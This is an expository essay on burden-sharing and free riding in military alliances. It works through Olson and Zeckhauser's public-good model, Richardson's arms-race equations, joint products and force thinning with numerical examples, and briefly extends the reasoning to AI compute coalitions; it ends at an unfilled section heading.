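# Free riding and burden-sharing in alliances, from arms races to AI coalitions

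## Alliances, public goods and arms races

A military alliance is an agreement among countries to help defend one another. Members usually keep their own armies and budgets, so each decides how much to spend on a defence that the others also fund. Economists have studied this decision since the 1960s, using the terms burden-sharing and free riding. Research on arms races, in which hostile countries build weapons in response to each other, goes back to the First World War. The two subjects overlap when the rivals in an arms race are alliances, as in Europe before 1914 and during the Cold War.

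The economic theory began with a puzzle about the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949 as a defence against the Soviet Union. The European members were much nearer the front line than the United States and less able to defend themselves alone, yet they spent a smaller share of their income on defence. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, reported that the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence in 1964. Portugal spent the most among the European members, at 7.7%, followed by Britain at 7.0%. West Germany, where a Soviet attack would probably have fallen first, spent 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Norway and Turkey, which both bordered the Soviet Union, spent 3.9% and 5.8%.

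Some observers at the time attributed the difference to American moral superiority or to a lack of responsibility in other countries. Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether national interest alone could explain it, and why NATO kept failing to provide the number of divisions that its own members had declared necessary. Their answer, which the next section explains, starts from the fact that allied defence protects a member whether or not that member has paid for it.

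Nearness to the threat now seems to affect defence spending, at least for the countries right beside it. According to *Defence Spending* (2026), a review of NATO's latest estimates by the Estonian research institute ICDS, Lithuania will spend 5.33% of gross domestic product on defence in 2026, Estonia 5.11%, Latvia 4.92% and Poland 4.68%. All four border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all will spend a much larger share than the United States, which will spend a little over 3%. Most other allies fall between 2% and 3%, though Slovenia, at 1.61%, is still below the target NATO set in 2014. The European allies and Canada together will spend 2.53%, up from 1.4% in 2014 (NATO 2026). A theory of alliances has to explain spending in both years.

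### Who benefits and who pays

Olson and Zeckhauser treated allied defence as a *public good*, meaning one that no one can withhold from any member of the group and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. They reasoned that once NATO could defend West Germany and France against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium as well cost next to nothing, and Belgium was protected whatever it paid. The description fits deterrence better than actual fighting because, as Olson and Zeckhauser conceded in a footnote, defending more territory in a war normally takes more troops.

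A country's *spill-in*, written Q₋ᵢ for country i, is the defence it receives from its allies' spending. It equals the alliance's total spending minus country i's own. On the 1964 figures, Luxembourg spent about $9 million on defence and had a spill-in of about $72.5 billion, if every allied dollar counts as defending Luxembourg. The United States had a spill-in of about $21 billion, less than half of its own spending.

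*Free riding* means spending less because others' spending already provides the benefit. If a government planned to buy ten air-defence batteries but orders six because an ally has stationed four across the border, it is free riding by this definition, even if it acts in good faith. Free riding is hard to observe because it depends on why spending is low. Luxembourg, for example, might have spent 1.7% of its income on defence even without allies.

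A country's *burden* is its contribution as a share of its national income. Lithuania has a heavier burden than the United States in 2026, although the American defence budget, at $850 billion, is larger than all the other allies' budgets combined. NATO measures contributions in money, counting what a national government pays for its own forces, for other allies' forces or for the alliance as a whole. This includes military pensions and research on projects that never lead to any equipment, but not civil defence. Two countries with the same burden can therefore supply different amounts of fighting strength.

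A *reaction function* gives the amount a country chooses to spend for each amount that others spend. Suppose a country would field 12 brigades if it stood alone, and one fewer for every two that its ally provides. It would then choose 10 brigades when the ally has 4, and 8 when the ally has 8. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no country gains by changing only its own choice. If two such countries form an alliance, 8 brigades each is a Nash equilibrium, because each prefers 8 when the other has 8. Each country is now defended by 16 brigades instead of 12, and pays for only 8. Both are better off than they were alone, but their combined forces have fallen by a third, from 24 brigades to 16.

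Enemies usually react the other way, with each side arming more when the other does. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so growth in either of those navies meant new British ships. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives this as a real example of the kind of reaction that the best-known model of arms races assumes.

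### Richardson's two equations

That model is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker who also made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. He began to write down equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In their usual form there are two, one for each side:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

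Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first side's arms grow. This rate rises with the rival's level of arms, and k, the *defence coefficient*, measures how strongly. The rate falls as the first side's own level rises, because arms cost money and people complain about paying, and a, the *fatigue coefficient*, measures this effect. The last term, g, is a standing *grievance* that adds to the rate whatever the rival does. The letters l, b and h do the same jobs for the second side. If arms are in billions of dollars and time is in years, k = 0.3 means that each billion dollars of rival arms adds $0.3 billion a year to the growth of the first side's arms.

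Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained that the grievance terms represent feelings about treaties, not weapons, and may be positive or negative. A contented country has a negative g. Richardson acknowledged that differential equations caricature the behaviour of nations, though he thought large groups behave more regularly than individuals.

The simplest case is the symmetric race, in which both sides have the same three coefficients. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that any gap between the two sides shrinks over time, at the rate k + a. Adding them gives the equation that matters:

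d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + 2g

When k is below a, fatigue outweighs fear and each side's arms level off at g/(a − k). When k is above a, every increase produces a larger one and both sides' arms grow without limit. Suppose two countries start with $20 billion of arms each, with a = 0.5 and g = 10. If k = 0.3, they each have about $46 billion after ten years and level off near $50 billion. If k = 0.6, they each have about $226 billion after ten years and $787 billion after twenty.

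These outcomes assume a positive grievance. When k is above a and both sides are contented, the model has a tipping point. With k = 0.6, a = 0.5 and g = −10, it is $100 billion each. Below that level arms dwindle, and above it they grow without limit, although neither side wants anything from the other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* highlight this case, which supports Richardson's suspicion that much of what people condemn as aggression is only defensiveness. In the model, disarmament alone is also not enough if both sides still have a grievance, because their arms start to increase again from zero.

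When the two sides have different coefficients, the condition for the race to settle is that the product of the fatigue coefficients, ab, exceeds the product of the defence coefficients, kl. The race may therefore settle even if one country reacts strongly to the other's arms. For example, if k = 0.8, l = 0.2 and both fatigue coefficients are 0.5, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.16. The race settles because the second country hardly reacts.

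Two variations of the model change whether a race settles. In one, which Richardson himself considered, each side responds to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. Such a race always settles, because whatever a country buys narrows the gap that alarmed it. Richardson concluded that this kind of rivalry could not be the full explanation, because arms races do occur. The other variation adds delay, since intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory-building all take time. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) proves that a race which meets the condition ab > kl still fails to settle if both sides respond too slowly. In the symmetric case, its limit on the delay is π/(2(a + k)), which is just under two years for the example above that settled at $50 billion. With a longer delay, the two sides would overshoot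 and swing back ever more widely.

Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assuming a symmetric race. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The model predicts that the yearly increase, plotted against the total, will fall on a straight line with slope k − a. The data fit such a line very closely, with a slope of about 0.73 a year, far above zero, the threshold for a runaway race. The line reached zero growth at a total of about £195 million. Richardson interpreted this as the amount of defence spending that good will between the two alliances could just offset. The 1909 total was already slightly above it.

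The fit is striking, but it rests on four data points. More generally, Smith notes that budgets can also grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, such as the pull of an arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third. Later attempts to estimate the equations from spending records have found only limited support for them. India and Pakistan were among the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model has a poor record of forecasting budgets, but it is still useful for reasoning about what would happen if countries reacted in a given way.

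### Alliances on both sides of the race

Richardson (1938) recalled in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* that his 1935 equations described the preparedness of two groups of nations. To test them, he added up the budgets within each alliance, which treats France and Russia as one country with one set of fears. This method does not allow for the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser noticed in NATO, where a government may spend less because its ally has spent more. France's budget rose from £48.6 million to £74.7 million and Russia's from £66.7 million to £92.0 million, but these increases do not rule out free riding, since France might have spent even more without a Russian ally.

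Combining the two theories takes some care because they describe different kinds of behaviour. An ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's model weighs defence against the other things its income could buy, and picks the amount it prefers. Countries in Richardson's model make no choices, which Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, lists as the gap in this family of models. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He also extended them to three or more nations, which gives a starting point for applying them to alliances.

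When each member of a bloc counts its allies' arms as its own, it has a reason to buy less. A rival bloc may see a larger combined force and buy more, or it may see that the members are all holding back and feel able to buy less too. Which of these effects is strongest depends on how fully allies can rely on one another's weapons and on whether they set their budgets separately or together.

The same question arises for an AI coalition, a group of countries that coordinates chip supply, export controls, or access to AI models and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run those models). A member that can use an ally's data centres and models has less reason to pay for its own. A rival outside the coalition has to consider what the members can do together, and may build faster in response.

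## Why allies spend less when they pool their arms

Olson and Zeckhauser began with a single government that divides its national income between defence and everything else. If I is its income and q its defence spending, it has c = I − q left for other consumption. Its security depends on the alliance's total defence, Q = q + Q₋ᵢ, its own spending plus its spill-in. They made their argument with diagrams, but a simple formula for the country's preferences gives the same results in numbers:

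U = (1 − w) ln c + w ln Q

U is the country's satisfaction, and the logarithms mean that each further unit of consumption or defence adds less to it than the one before. The *security weight*, w, is the weight the country gives to shared security relative to other consumption. The examples below use w = 0.1 unless otherwise noted.

The country's *marginal benefit* from defence is the amount of consumption it would give up for one more unit. With this formula it equals wc/((1 − w)Q), so it falls as total defence rises. The government goes on buying until the marginal benefit has dropped to the cost of a unit, which is 1. Solving for q gives the reaction function:

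q = wI − (1 − w)Q₋ᵢ

If the right-hand side is negative, the country spends nothing. A country with an income of 100 (in billions of dollars, say) spends 10 on defence if it has no allies, and 0.9 less for every 1 its allies provide. The cut is large because, as Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out, free defence works like extra income. If the country's income rose by 1, it would spend 0.1 of that on defence and 0.9 on other things. If an ally provides 1 of defence instead, the country can reach the same result by cutting its own defence budget by 0.9, so total defence rises by only 0.1.

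Olson and Zeckhauser left the enemy's spending out of their model, reasoning that it affects a country with or without allies and has little to do with how allies treat each other.

### Two allies with nearly equal incomes

Suppose two countries with incomes of 100 and 95 form an alliance. Alone, they would spend 10 and 9.5. As allies, their reaction functions are q₁ = 10 − 0.9q₂ and q₂ = 9.5 − 0.9q₁. The only pair of budgets that satisfies both is the Nash equilibrium, in which the larger ally spends 7.63 and the smaller 2.63, for a total of 10.26.

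The total is too low by the allies' own standards. At 10.26, one more unit of defence is worth 1 to the larger ally and 1 to the smaller, so it is worth 2 to the alliance and costs 1. Neither buys it, because the buyer would pay the whole cost and get half the benefit. The best total for the alliance is the one at which the allies' marginal benefits *add up* to the cost. In this example that is 19.5, almost twice what they provide. It is also exactly what the two countries would have spent on their own, so the whole shortfall comes from the cuts each makes after joining. (That coincidence depends on the formula and would not hold for all preferences.)

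More allies make the shortfall worse. Ten allies with incomes of 100 would each spend 1.10, for a total of 10.99, when the best total is 100. Two such countries would provide 10.53, so the other eight add less than half a unit. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) likewise describe the undersupply as particularly serious when there are many contributors.

The example also shows how unequal the burdens become. The larger ally's income is about 5% higher, but it spends nearly three times as much, 7.6% of its income against 2.8%. Making the smaller ally a little poorer removes its contribution altogether:

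| Smaller ally's income | Larger ally (income 100) spends | Smaller ally spends | Total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10.53 | 20.0 |
| 95 | 7.63 | 2.63 | 10.26 | 19.5 |
| 92 | 9.05 | 1.05 | 10.11 | 19.2 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 15.0 |

The cut-off is an income of 90 because the larger ally spends 10 by itself, and that spill-in of 10 reduces the smaller ally's arms spending by 9. An ally with an income of 90 would have spent only 9 alone, so it now spends nothing.

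Olson and Zeckhauser explained the inequality with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which have the same tastes and income per person, though Big Atlantis has twice the population. Suppose Big Atlantis starts by spending twice as much, in proportion to its size. Both countries enjoy the same total defence, and another unit would cost the same in either, but it would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because twice as many people there would benefit. The two countries therefore cannot both be content with the total. Either Big Atlantis will want to spend more or Little Atlantis will want to spend less, and both changes shift the burden towards Big Atlantis.

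Olson and Zeckhauser concluded in 1966 that alliances supply too little defence and that their larger members carry a disproportionate share of the cost. By "larger" they meant the country that puts the higher absolute value on the alliance's defence, which need not be the richer one. If two allies each have an income of 100, but one gives security a weight of 0.11 and the other 0.10, the first spends 10.55 and the second 0.50. A border state may therefore spend heavily while an equally rich ally further from the danger spends very little.

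Taken literally, the example predicts far more free riding than NATO has ever had. In 1964 West Germany had the second-largest economy in the alliance, with less than a sixth of American income. If every ally had the same security weight of 0.1, all of them except the United States would have spent nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser knew that their simplest case was too extreme, and noted that a small country can probably get a good deal of conventional strength from the first few per cent of its income, before the cost of calling up more people starts to climb. Even a small member also has reason to keep an army for purposes its allies do not share, such as Portugal's war in Angola.

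### All-out war

A government that would spend all of any extra income on defence has no reason to cut its own defence budget when its allies arm. Olson and Zeckhauser called defence a *superior good* in that case, and thought it was likely to be one, or nearly one, in all-out war or extreme insecurity. For example, a government with an income of 100 may have already cut civilian consumption to 50, the least it will accept. It will spend the other 50 on the war whether its ally provides 10 or 40, so the burden does not tend to shift to the larger ally.

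They allowed no such exception to the conclusion about total supply. As long as the allies would value more defence, each still stops where another unit is worth its cost to that country alone. (A government at a hard limit like the one just described is a special case, since it has nothing more to give.)

Their example was Britain between 1941 and 1944. As the United States mobilised, Britain's allies grew stronger every year, yet Britain's own effort held steady or rose. They relied partly on the official history, *British War Economy* (Hancock and Gowing, 1949), and its chapter *Manpower* supports them. According to the chapter, Britain used help from the Dominions and the United States to push more of its own resources into direct forms of war-making, rather than treating it as a reason to slacken. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the British army was at 84% of its final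 strength, the air force 81% and the navy 53%, so all three grew after the Americans entered the war.

Britain's armed forces and munitions industries stopped growing because the country ran short of people. In late 1942 the armed services and industry wanted about 2.7 million more men and women over eighteen months. Officials could find only 1.6 million without cutting civilian living standards more than they were willing to recommend. By the summer of 1943 Britain could not increase, or even maintain, the combined size of the forces and the munitions industries.

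This fits the idea of a superior good, but the danger was growing along with the allied forces. Britain had suffered severe losses in the Far East and was preparing to invade North Africa and then the Continent. It also expected to make much of the equipment it had once hoped to get from America. Some of the sustained effort was probably a response to these new demands, and we cannot tell from the record how much Britain would have spent if its allies had grown stronger and nothing else had changed.

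### Why large allies bargain from weakness

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that in peacetime, a large ally that pays most of the bill is in a surprisingly poor position to demand more from the others. Alliance treaties usually bind members to defend one another without fixing who pays what, so a large country that signs gives up its best threat, leaving a reluctant small ally undefended. Even before the treaty, the threat might not be credible, because the large country would be worse off if the common enemy gained the small country's territory and resources.

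The large ally would lose the most if it threatened to cut its own forces and followed through, because it values those forces more than anyone else does. If the Soviet Union was as dangerous as American policy assumed, a United States that disarmed to make Europe pay might have had no later chance to rearm and enjoy the savings. The large ally also gains little when a small one spends more. If Luxembourg had doubled its 1964 defence budget, NATO's total spending would have risen by roughly one part in 8,000. Luxembourg had a great deal to gain from keeping the American contribution high.

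Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that appeals to fairness would not help either, because a small ally's low spending follows from its national interest just as a large ally's high spending does. They expected American lectures on the subject to cause little but division.

All this assumes that neither ally can commit itself first. In the equilibrium above, each takes the other's budget as given, as if they announced their budgets at the same time. If the larger ally could irreversibly fix its budget first, it would do best to spend nothing. The smaller ally would then have to spend 9.5, as it would alone, and would gain nothing from the alliance. Total defence would drop from 10.26 to 9.5. Similarly, if the smaller ally committed itself to zero first, the larger one would spend 10.

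The advantage therefore goes to the ally that can make a refusal believable, and Olson and Zeckhauser's points about threats give reasons why a large ally usually cannot. Some evidence suggests that refusals also provoke resistance. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people paid into a shared good at the same time or one after the other. Taking turns lowered the total, as the theory predicts. But people who moved second sometimes punished a low first payment by giving less than was in their own interest, which pushed first movers to give more than they otherwise would. The predicted advantage of moving first did not appear. Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects, though a parliament that thinks an ally is exploiting it could plausibly react the same way.

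### Sharing the cost of each extra unit

Allies spend too little because each pays the full cost of the defence it buys but gets only part of the benefit, so Olson and Zeckhauser proposed splitting the cost of every additional unit in proportion to the benefits. In the two-ally example, the larger country would pay 51.3% of each unit and the smaller 48.7%. At those prices, both want 19.5 units in total, which is the best total. The larger pays 10 and the smaller 9.5, the same share of their incomes. Olson and Zeckhauser credited a similar idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested fixing each country's percentage and leaving the total open. A country with a 10% share would then get ten dollars of defence for every dollar it spent.

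This would solve both problems in the model, but the smaller ally would refuse it. Free riding leaves it with 92.4 to consume and total defence of 10.26. Under the new scheme it would have 85.5 and 19.5, which is slightly worse by its own preferences. Buchholz and colleagues found that everyone gains from cost shares based on benefits if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. In the two-country example, an income gap of 5% is already too wide for both to gain.

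The allies can get round the difficulty because, as Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out, only the cost of the last units has to be shared in proportion to the benefits. Members may divide the rest of the bill in any way they like. If the larger ally pays 11.5 of the 19.5 and the smaller pays 8, both are better off than when they free ride. The same is true of any division in which the smaller ally pays between about 5.5 and 9. The allies could still disagree about where in that range to settle, and both would have reason to understate how much they value defence.

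Some schemes that sound fair would lead allies to spend too much on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, considered a rule under which each ally pays the others whatever their defence spending is worth to it. An ally that buys another unit then collects its full value to everyone else, which by itself would give the ally the right incentive. But the purchase also makes the ally less dependent on the others' forces, so it owes them less, and this second reward leads every ally to buy too much.

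The 1966 paper's other remedy is political union, even if only among the smaller members. Suppose an ally with an income of 100 has two partners with incomes of 60 each. Both partners are below the cut-off of 90, so they spend nothing and the first ally spends 10. If the partners merge into one country with an income of 120 and the same security weight, the new country spends 12 and the first ally spends nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that a union of small European members could be in America's interest for similar reasons.

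### Unequal costs and divided governments

The 1966 model assumes that a unit of defence costs the same everywhere, but small differences in cost matter a great deal between nearly equal allies. If the smaller ally in the example can buy defence 10% more cheaply, it spends 7.37 and the larger ally spends 2.63, which almost exactly reverses their burdens. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that cost differences would upset their conclusions, because allies differ so much more in how highly they value defence. That is reasonable for allies as unequal as the United States and Luxembourg.

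In their 1967 paper, Olson and Zeckhauser were more concerned with waste. In the case just described, the two allies spend 10 between them and get 10.8 units of defence. If they spent the same money entirely in the cheaper country, they would get 11.1. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance like NATO buys too little defence and, as a separate inefficiency, buys some of it in the wrong places. They gave vaccination as an example. If one person's shot also protects a neighbour, but the neighbour's shot doesn't protect that person, people who decide separately may buy the right number of shots and still have too little immunity, because the wrong people take them. An alliance can likewise spend what looks like enough in total and still have inadequate forces.

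Olson and Zeckhauser's answer was to apply *comparative advantage*, the principle that each country should specialise in what it can produce while giving up the least of other goods. A country that is efficient at defence would supply more of it, and its allies would send other goods in return. Countries could also specialise within defence. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that the United States might provide NATO's missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry.

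Olson and Zeckhauser accepted that governments often have good reasons to prefer self-sufficiency. A country that has given up its navy depends on its ally's willingness to send one. NATO's funding arrangements are a further obstacle to specialisation, because each member pays the full cost of its own forces and so decides for itself which forces to keep. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that sharing the cost of additional forces would help here too, since allies could use their payments to steer one another towards specialisation.

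The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker pursuing its view of the national interest. Real budgets come out of arguments among ministries, even in wartime. In 1942 Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production blamed its missed targets on a shortage of workers, while the Ministry of Labour replied that the factories were wasting the workers they had. *Manpower* describes how an official inquiry failed to settle the dispute. That winter the War Cabinet cut the departments' combined demands by 1.1 million people, largely on Churchill's proposals. Britain did have someone who could weigh one use of resources against another, roughly as the model assumes. A peacetime coalition government may not, and its defence budget may change slowly however much its allies spend. Olson and Zeckhauser themselves observed that governments find it hard to raise taxes far above customary levels.

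### Money that moves between allies

In the model, a rich ally cannot strengthen the alliance by giving money to a poorer one if both already contribute to defence. If the larger ally in the example gives 1 to the smaller, their incomes become 99 and 96. The larger then spends 6.63 on defence, which is 1 less than before, and the smaller spends 3.63, which is 1 more. The total is still 10.26, and both consume the same amount as before.

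Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this holds for any number of contributors, even if they have different tastes. The reason is easy to see in the example. Each contributor buys defence until its marginal benefit, c/(9Q), equals 1, so its consumption must be nine times total defence. Two contributors therefore consume 18Q between them. Adding the Q they spend on defence accounts for their whole combined income:

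195 = 18Q + Q

This gives Q = 10.26. The equation contains only the allies' *combined* income, which a transfer between them does not change, so Q stays the same. It also follows that allies with the same tastes who both contribute end up with the same consumption, here 92.37 each. The larger ally spends all of its additional income of 5 on defence and is no better off than its partner.

A country can offset money it gives away only by cutting its existing defence spending, so the result fails for transfers larger than that spending. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that large transfers change who contributes, and therefore the total provided. If the smaller ally gives 5 to the larger, the smaller ally stops spending on defence, and the larger, with an income of 105, provides 10.5.

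Other conditions are harder for an alliance to meet. Warr's proof covers one public good and does not extend directly to two, but NATO provides both nuclear and conventional protection. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result also depends on contributors ignoring how their purchases affect the prices of other goods. A household can safely ignore this effect, but a country that moves a large part of its industry into arms production may not be able to. The basic prediction held in at least one laboratory test. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, experimenters unexpectedly moved income among the members of a group, and the group's total contribution to a shared good did not change, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

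Payments from allies that spend nothing on defence can raise total defence spending, because these allies have no defence budget to cut in response. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of this research, describes a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which non-contributors gain by giving money to a contributor. Suppose a large ally with an income of 100 spends 10 on defence, which also protects thirty small allies that each have an income of 50 and spend nothing. If each small ally sends it 1, its income rises to 130 and it chooses to spend 13. The extra protection is worth more to each small ally than the payment, and the large ally is better off too, even though it promised nothing in return. But a small ally that sent 1 by itself would raise total defence spending by only 0.1, so each would rather let the other twenty-nine pay.

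## When an ally's arms only partly replace one's own

The theory so far assumes that a dollar of allied military spending is worth as much to a country as a dollar of its own, which is partly why it predicts more free riding than NATO has had. Allied arms can fall short of a country's own in several ways. A country's own forces may do things for it that an ally's never will. Forces may also not simply add up, so that another allied division contributes a great deal or nothing. Finally, the ally may not come to the country's defense.

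### Benefits the spender keeps

Olson and Zeckhauser knew that Portugal was buying arms for Angola as well as for NATO. The Belgian economist Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou took up the point in 1967, and Todd Sandler's *Impurity of Defense* (1977) built it into the theory of alliances. Murdoch and Sandler (1982), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*, refined the model to fit alliances with nuclear weapons. In this work, the same defence spending yields several benefits, called *joint products*, some shared with allies and some kept by the spender. Arce and Sandler (2002), in *Regional Public Goods*, note that troops who help deter an enemy can also deal with a natural disaster or unrest at home.

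Suppose each unit of spending, q, yields α units of private benefit, x, and β units of shared deterrence. Allies' spending adds to the total deterrence, Z, but not to x:

x = αq

Z = β(q + Q₋ᵢ)

The country has c = I − q left to consume, and it goes on buying until the two benefits of another unit are together worth what the unit costs:

α·MBₓ + β·MB_Z = 1

MBₓ and MB_Z are the marginal benefits of x and Z. If α is 0 and β is 1, this is the condition from the pure public-good model. A larger spill-in lowers MB_Z, as before. But no ally supplies x, so a country that wants x has to pay for it itself.

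A formula like the earlier one makes this concrete:

U = 0.88 ln c + 0.02 ln x + 0.10 ln Z

Because of the logarithms, α and β have no effect on the choice (doubling either one only adds a constant to U), so the weights determine the mix. The country spends the amount at which

0.88/(I − q) = 0.02/q + 0.10/(q + Q₋ᵢ)

The left side is the satisfaction the country loses by consuming one unit less, and the right side is what it gains from the private and shared benefits of one more unit of defence. With an income of 50 and a spill-in of 10, both sides equal 0.0183 at q = 2. The pure public-good formula with w = 0.1 gives 5 − 9 = −4, so the same country would spend nothing. It would still spend nothing if w were 0.12, the combined weight on defence in the new formula.

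| Spill-in | Spending with joint products | Spending in the pure model (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0 |

Allied spending still displaces a lot of the country's own, but no spill-in, however large, would push its budget below 1.11.

Burdens also become more equal. In the pure model, allies with incomes of 100 and 95 spend 7.63 and 2.63. With the new weights they spend 7.74 and 6.65, or 7.7% and 7.0% of their incomes. A private benefit with a weight of only 0.02 therefore removes most of the exploitation between near equals. More of it remains between very unequal allies, who spend 10.6% and 3.9% of their incomes when those incomes are 100 and 50.

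The alliance still buys too little, but two allies with incomes of 100 now provide 61% of the best total, up from 53% in the pure model. Arce and Sandler note that an ally can free ride only on the part of the benefit it cannot be kept from enjoying.

Warr's result about transfers also fails. If the ally with an income of 100 gives 1 to the ally with 50, their total spending falls from 12.56 to 12.46, even though both contribute before and after. A unit the recipient buys no longer fully replaces one the donor gives up.

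### When allied spending raises a country's own

Murdoch and Sandler showed that a country's response to spill-ins depends on how the private and shared benefits affect each other's value, and on how the country uses extra income. In the formula above, a country can enjoy either benefit without much of the other. But if each benefit is worth more when there is more of the other, the two are *complements*, and a spill-in can raise the country's own spending.

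A border state's troops may hold the ports, roads and airfields that reinforcements would use. If each unit of its own forces, q, can support up to three units of allied forces, its usable defence is the smaller of 4q and q + Q₋ᵢ, where Q₋ᵢ is the amount its allies offer. With an income of 50 and a security weight of 0.1, the state spends 2 if its allies offer 6, just enough to receive them all. If they offer 12, it doubles its spending to 4. When the offer is below about 4, the state free rides in the ordinary way, spending less as its allies offer more. When the offer exceeds 15, the state keeps its spending at 5 and leaves the extra reinforcements unused.

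In *The Cold War*, a set of lecture slides, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2019) suggests telling allies from rivals by how their budgets move, not by what governments say about their friendships. He would count a country as an ally if it cuts back when another arms, and as a rival if it arms too. The border state complicates this test because it would look like a rival, although it relies on its allies completely.

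Allies are sometimes also rivals. Saudi Arabia and its smaller Gulf neighbours financed Saddam Hussein's war against Iran in the 1980s, but they formed the Gulf Cooperation Council partly because they did not trust him. He invaded Kuwait in 1990. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) uses this case to introduce a model of alliances between countries that may later fight each other.

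Their model has three countries, each of which divides its resources between production and arms. A side's chance of winning a war equals its share of all arms, and the winner takes whatever the loser did not spend on arms. If the countries are equally rich and have no allies, each puts two-thirds of its resources into arms. When two of them form an alliance and trust each other, each cuts this to about 30%, even though the allies divide any winnings according to their military contributions. As usual, the stronger ally contributes proportionally more. If the allies have 35% and 25% of all resources, the stronger commits 40% of what it has and the weaker 31%.

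Niou and Zeigler then added the possibility that the alliance breaks down. In this version, each ally arms more in advance, which improves their chance of beating the common enemy. The weaker partner commits the larger share of its resources, the reverse of what the exploitation hypothesis predicts, presumably because it has more to fear from its partner. But such an alliance is less likely to last.

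### Longer borders

Missile deterrence protects an extra member at little cost, but troops stationed in one place can't defend another at the same time. Arce and Sandler give border surveillance as a standard example of a good that is only partly public, because effort on one stretch leaves less for the rest. Economists who study alliances call this *force thinning*.

An alliance with 12 divisions along a 600-kilometre front has one for every 50 kilometres. If a new member brings 3 divisions and another 300 kilometres of exposed border, the alliance has more troops but only one division for every 60 kilometres, and it would need 3 more to restore the old density. A different newcomer with 3 divisions might fill a gap between existing members and shorten the front to 500 kilometres, which would give the alliance one division for every 33 kilometres. Whether enlargement helps the existing members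 therefore depends a good deal on how it changes the length of the front.

Thinning gives governments a reason not to free ride, because a division guarding an ally's frontier cannot also guard theirs. Distance has a similar effect. Harrison summarises political scientist Wallace Thies's study of seven pairs of allies before 1945. In five of them, including France and Poland, the partners had little access to each other's territory, and the smaller and poorer countries tended to carry the heavier burdens. The exceptions were Belgium and Czechoslovakia, which could both free ride on France. Czechoslovakia could do so because only Germany separated it from France, and French pressure on the Rhineland helped it directly.

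### From massive retaliation to flexible response

The mix of private and shared benefits also depends on how an alliance plans to fight. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely more on "deterrent power" and less on local defence. Under this doctrine, known as *massive retaliation*, a Soviet attack on any ally risked an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A Belgian division added very little to that threat. NATO was probably closer to the pure public-good model then than at any other time, and Olson and Zeckhauser were collecting their figures during the same period.

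The threat became harder to believe as Soviet forces gained the ability to strike American cities. In 1970 Henry Kissinger asked whether a president's only option should be the mass destruction of enemy civilians, certain that the mass slaughter of Americans would follow. The alternative was *flexible response*, a doctrine of having many ways to fight, starting with conventional forces and keeping the option to escalate. NATO adopted it in the late 1960s, according to *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* (2023). Harrison dates the change to 1974, when the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced a shift in nuclear planning. In Harrison's view, the change signalled to allies that they would have to start by defending themselves, which made their own conventional forces more valuable to them.

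The joint-product formula shows how much this could matter. The country with an income of 50 would spend 6 alone as long as the weights on private and shared benefits sum to 0.12. How much it spends with a spill-in of 10 depends on how that 0.12 divides:

| Weight on private benefit | Weight on shared defence | Spending with a spill-in of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 4.03 |
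| 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.42 |

A change of doctrine could therefore more than double an ally's budget with no change in its income, its allies' spending or the enemy. Nobody can observe these weights directly, so the statistical evidence on NATO before and after the change, which a later section assesses, is indirect. *NATO's Approach* also notes that the alliance's missions abroad since the 1990s have made defence more of a public good again, because they have benefited all members whether or not they took part.

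Even massive retaliation was never a purely public good. Britain and France paid for their own nuclear weapons during those years, which would make little sense if they had seen American weapons as a perfect substitute. Harrison concludes that the American guarantee was not fully credible even then.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

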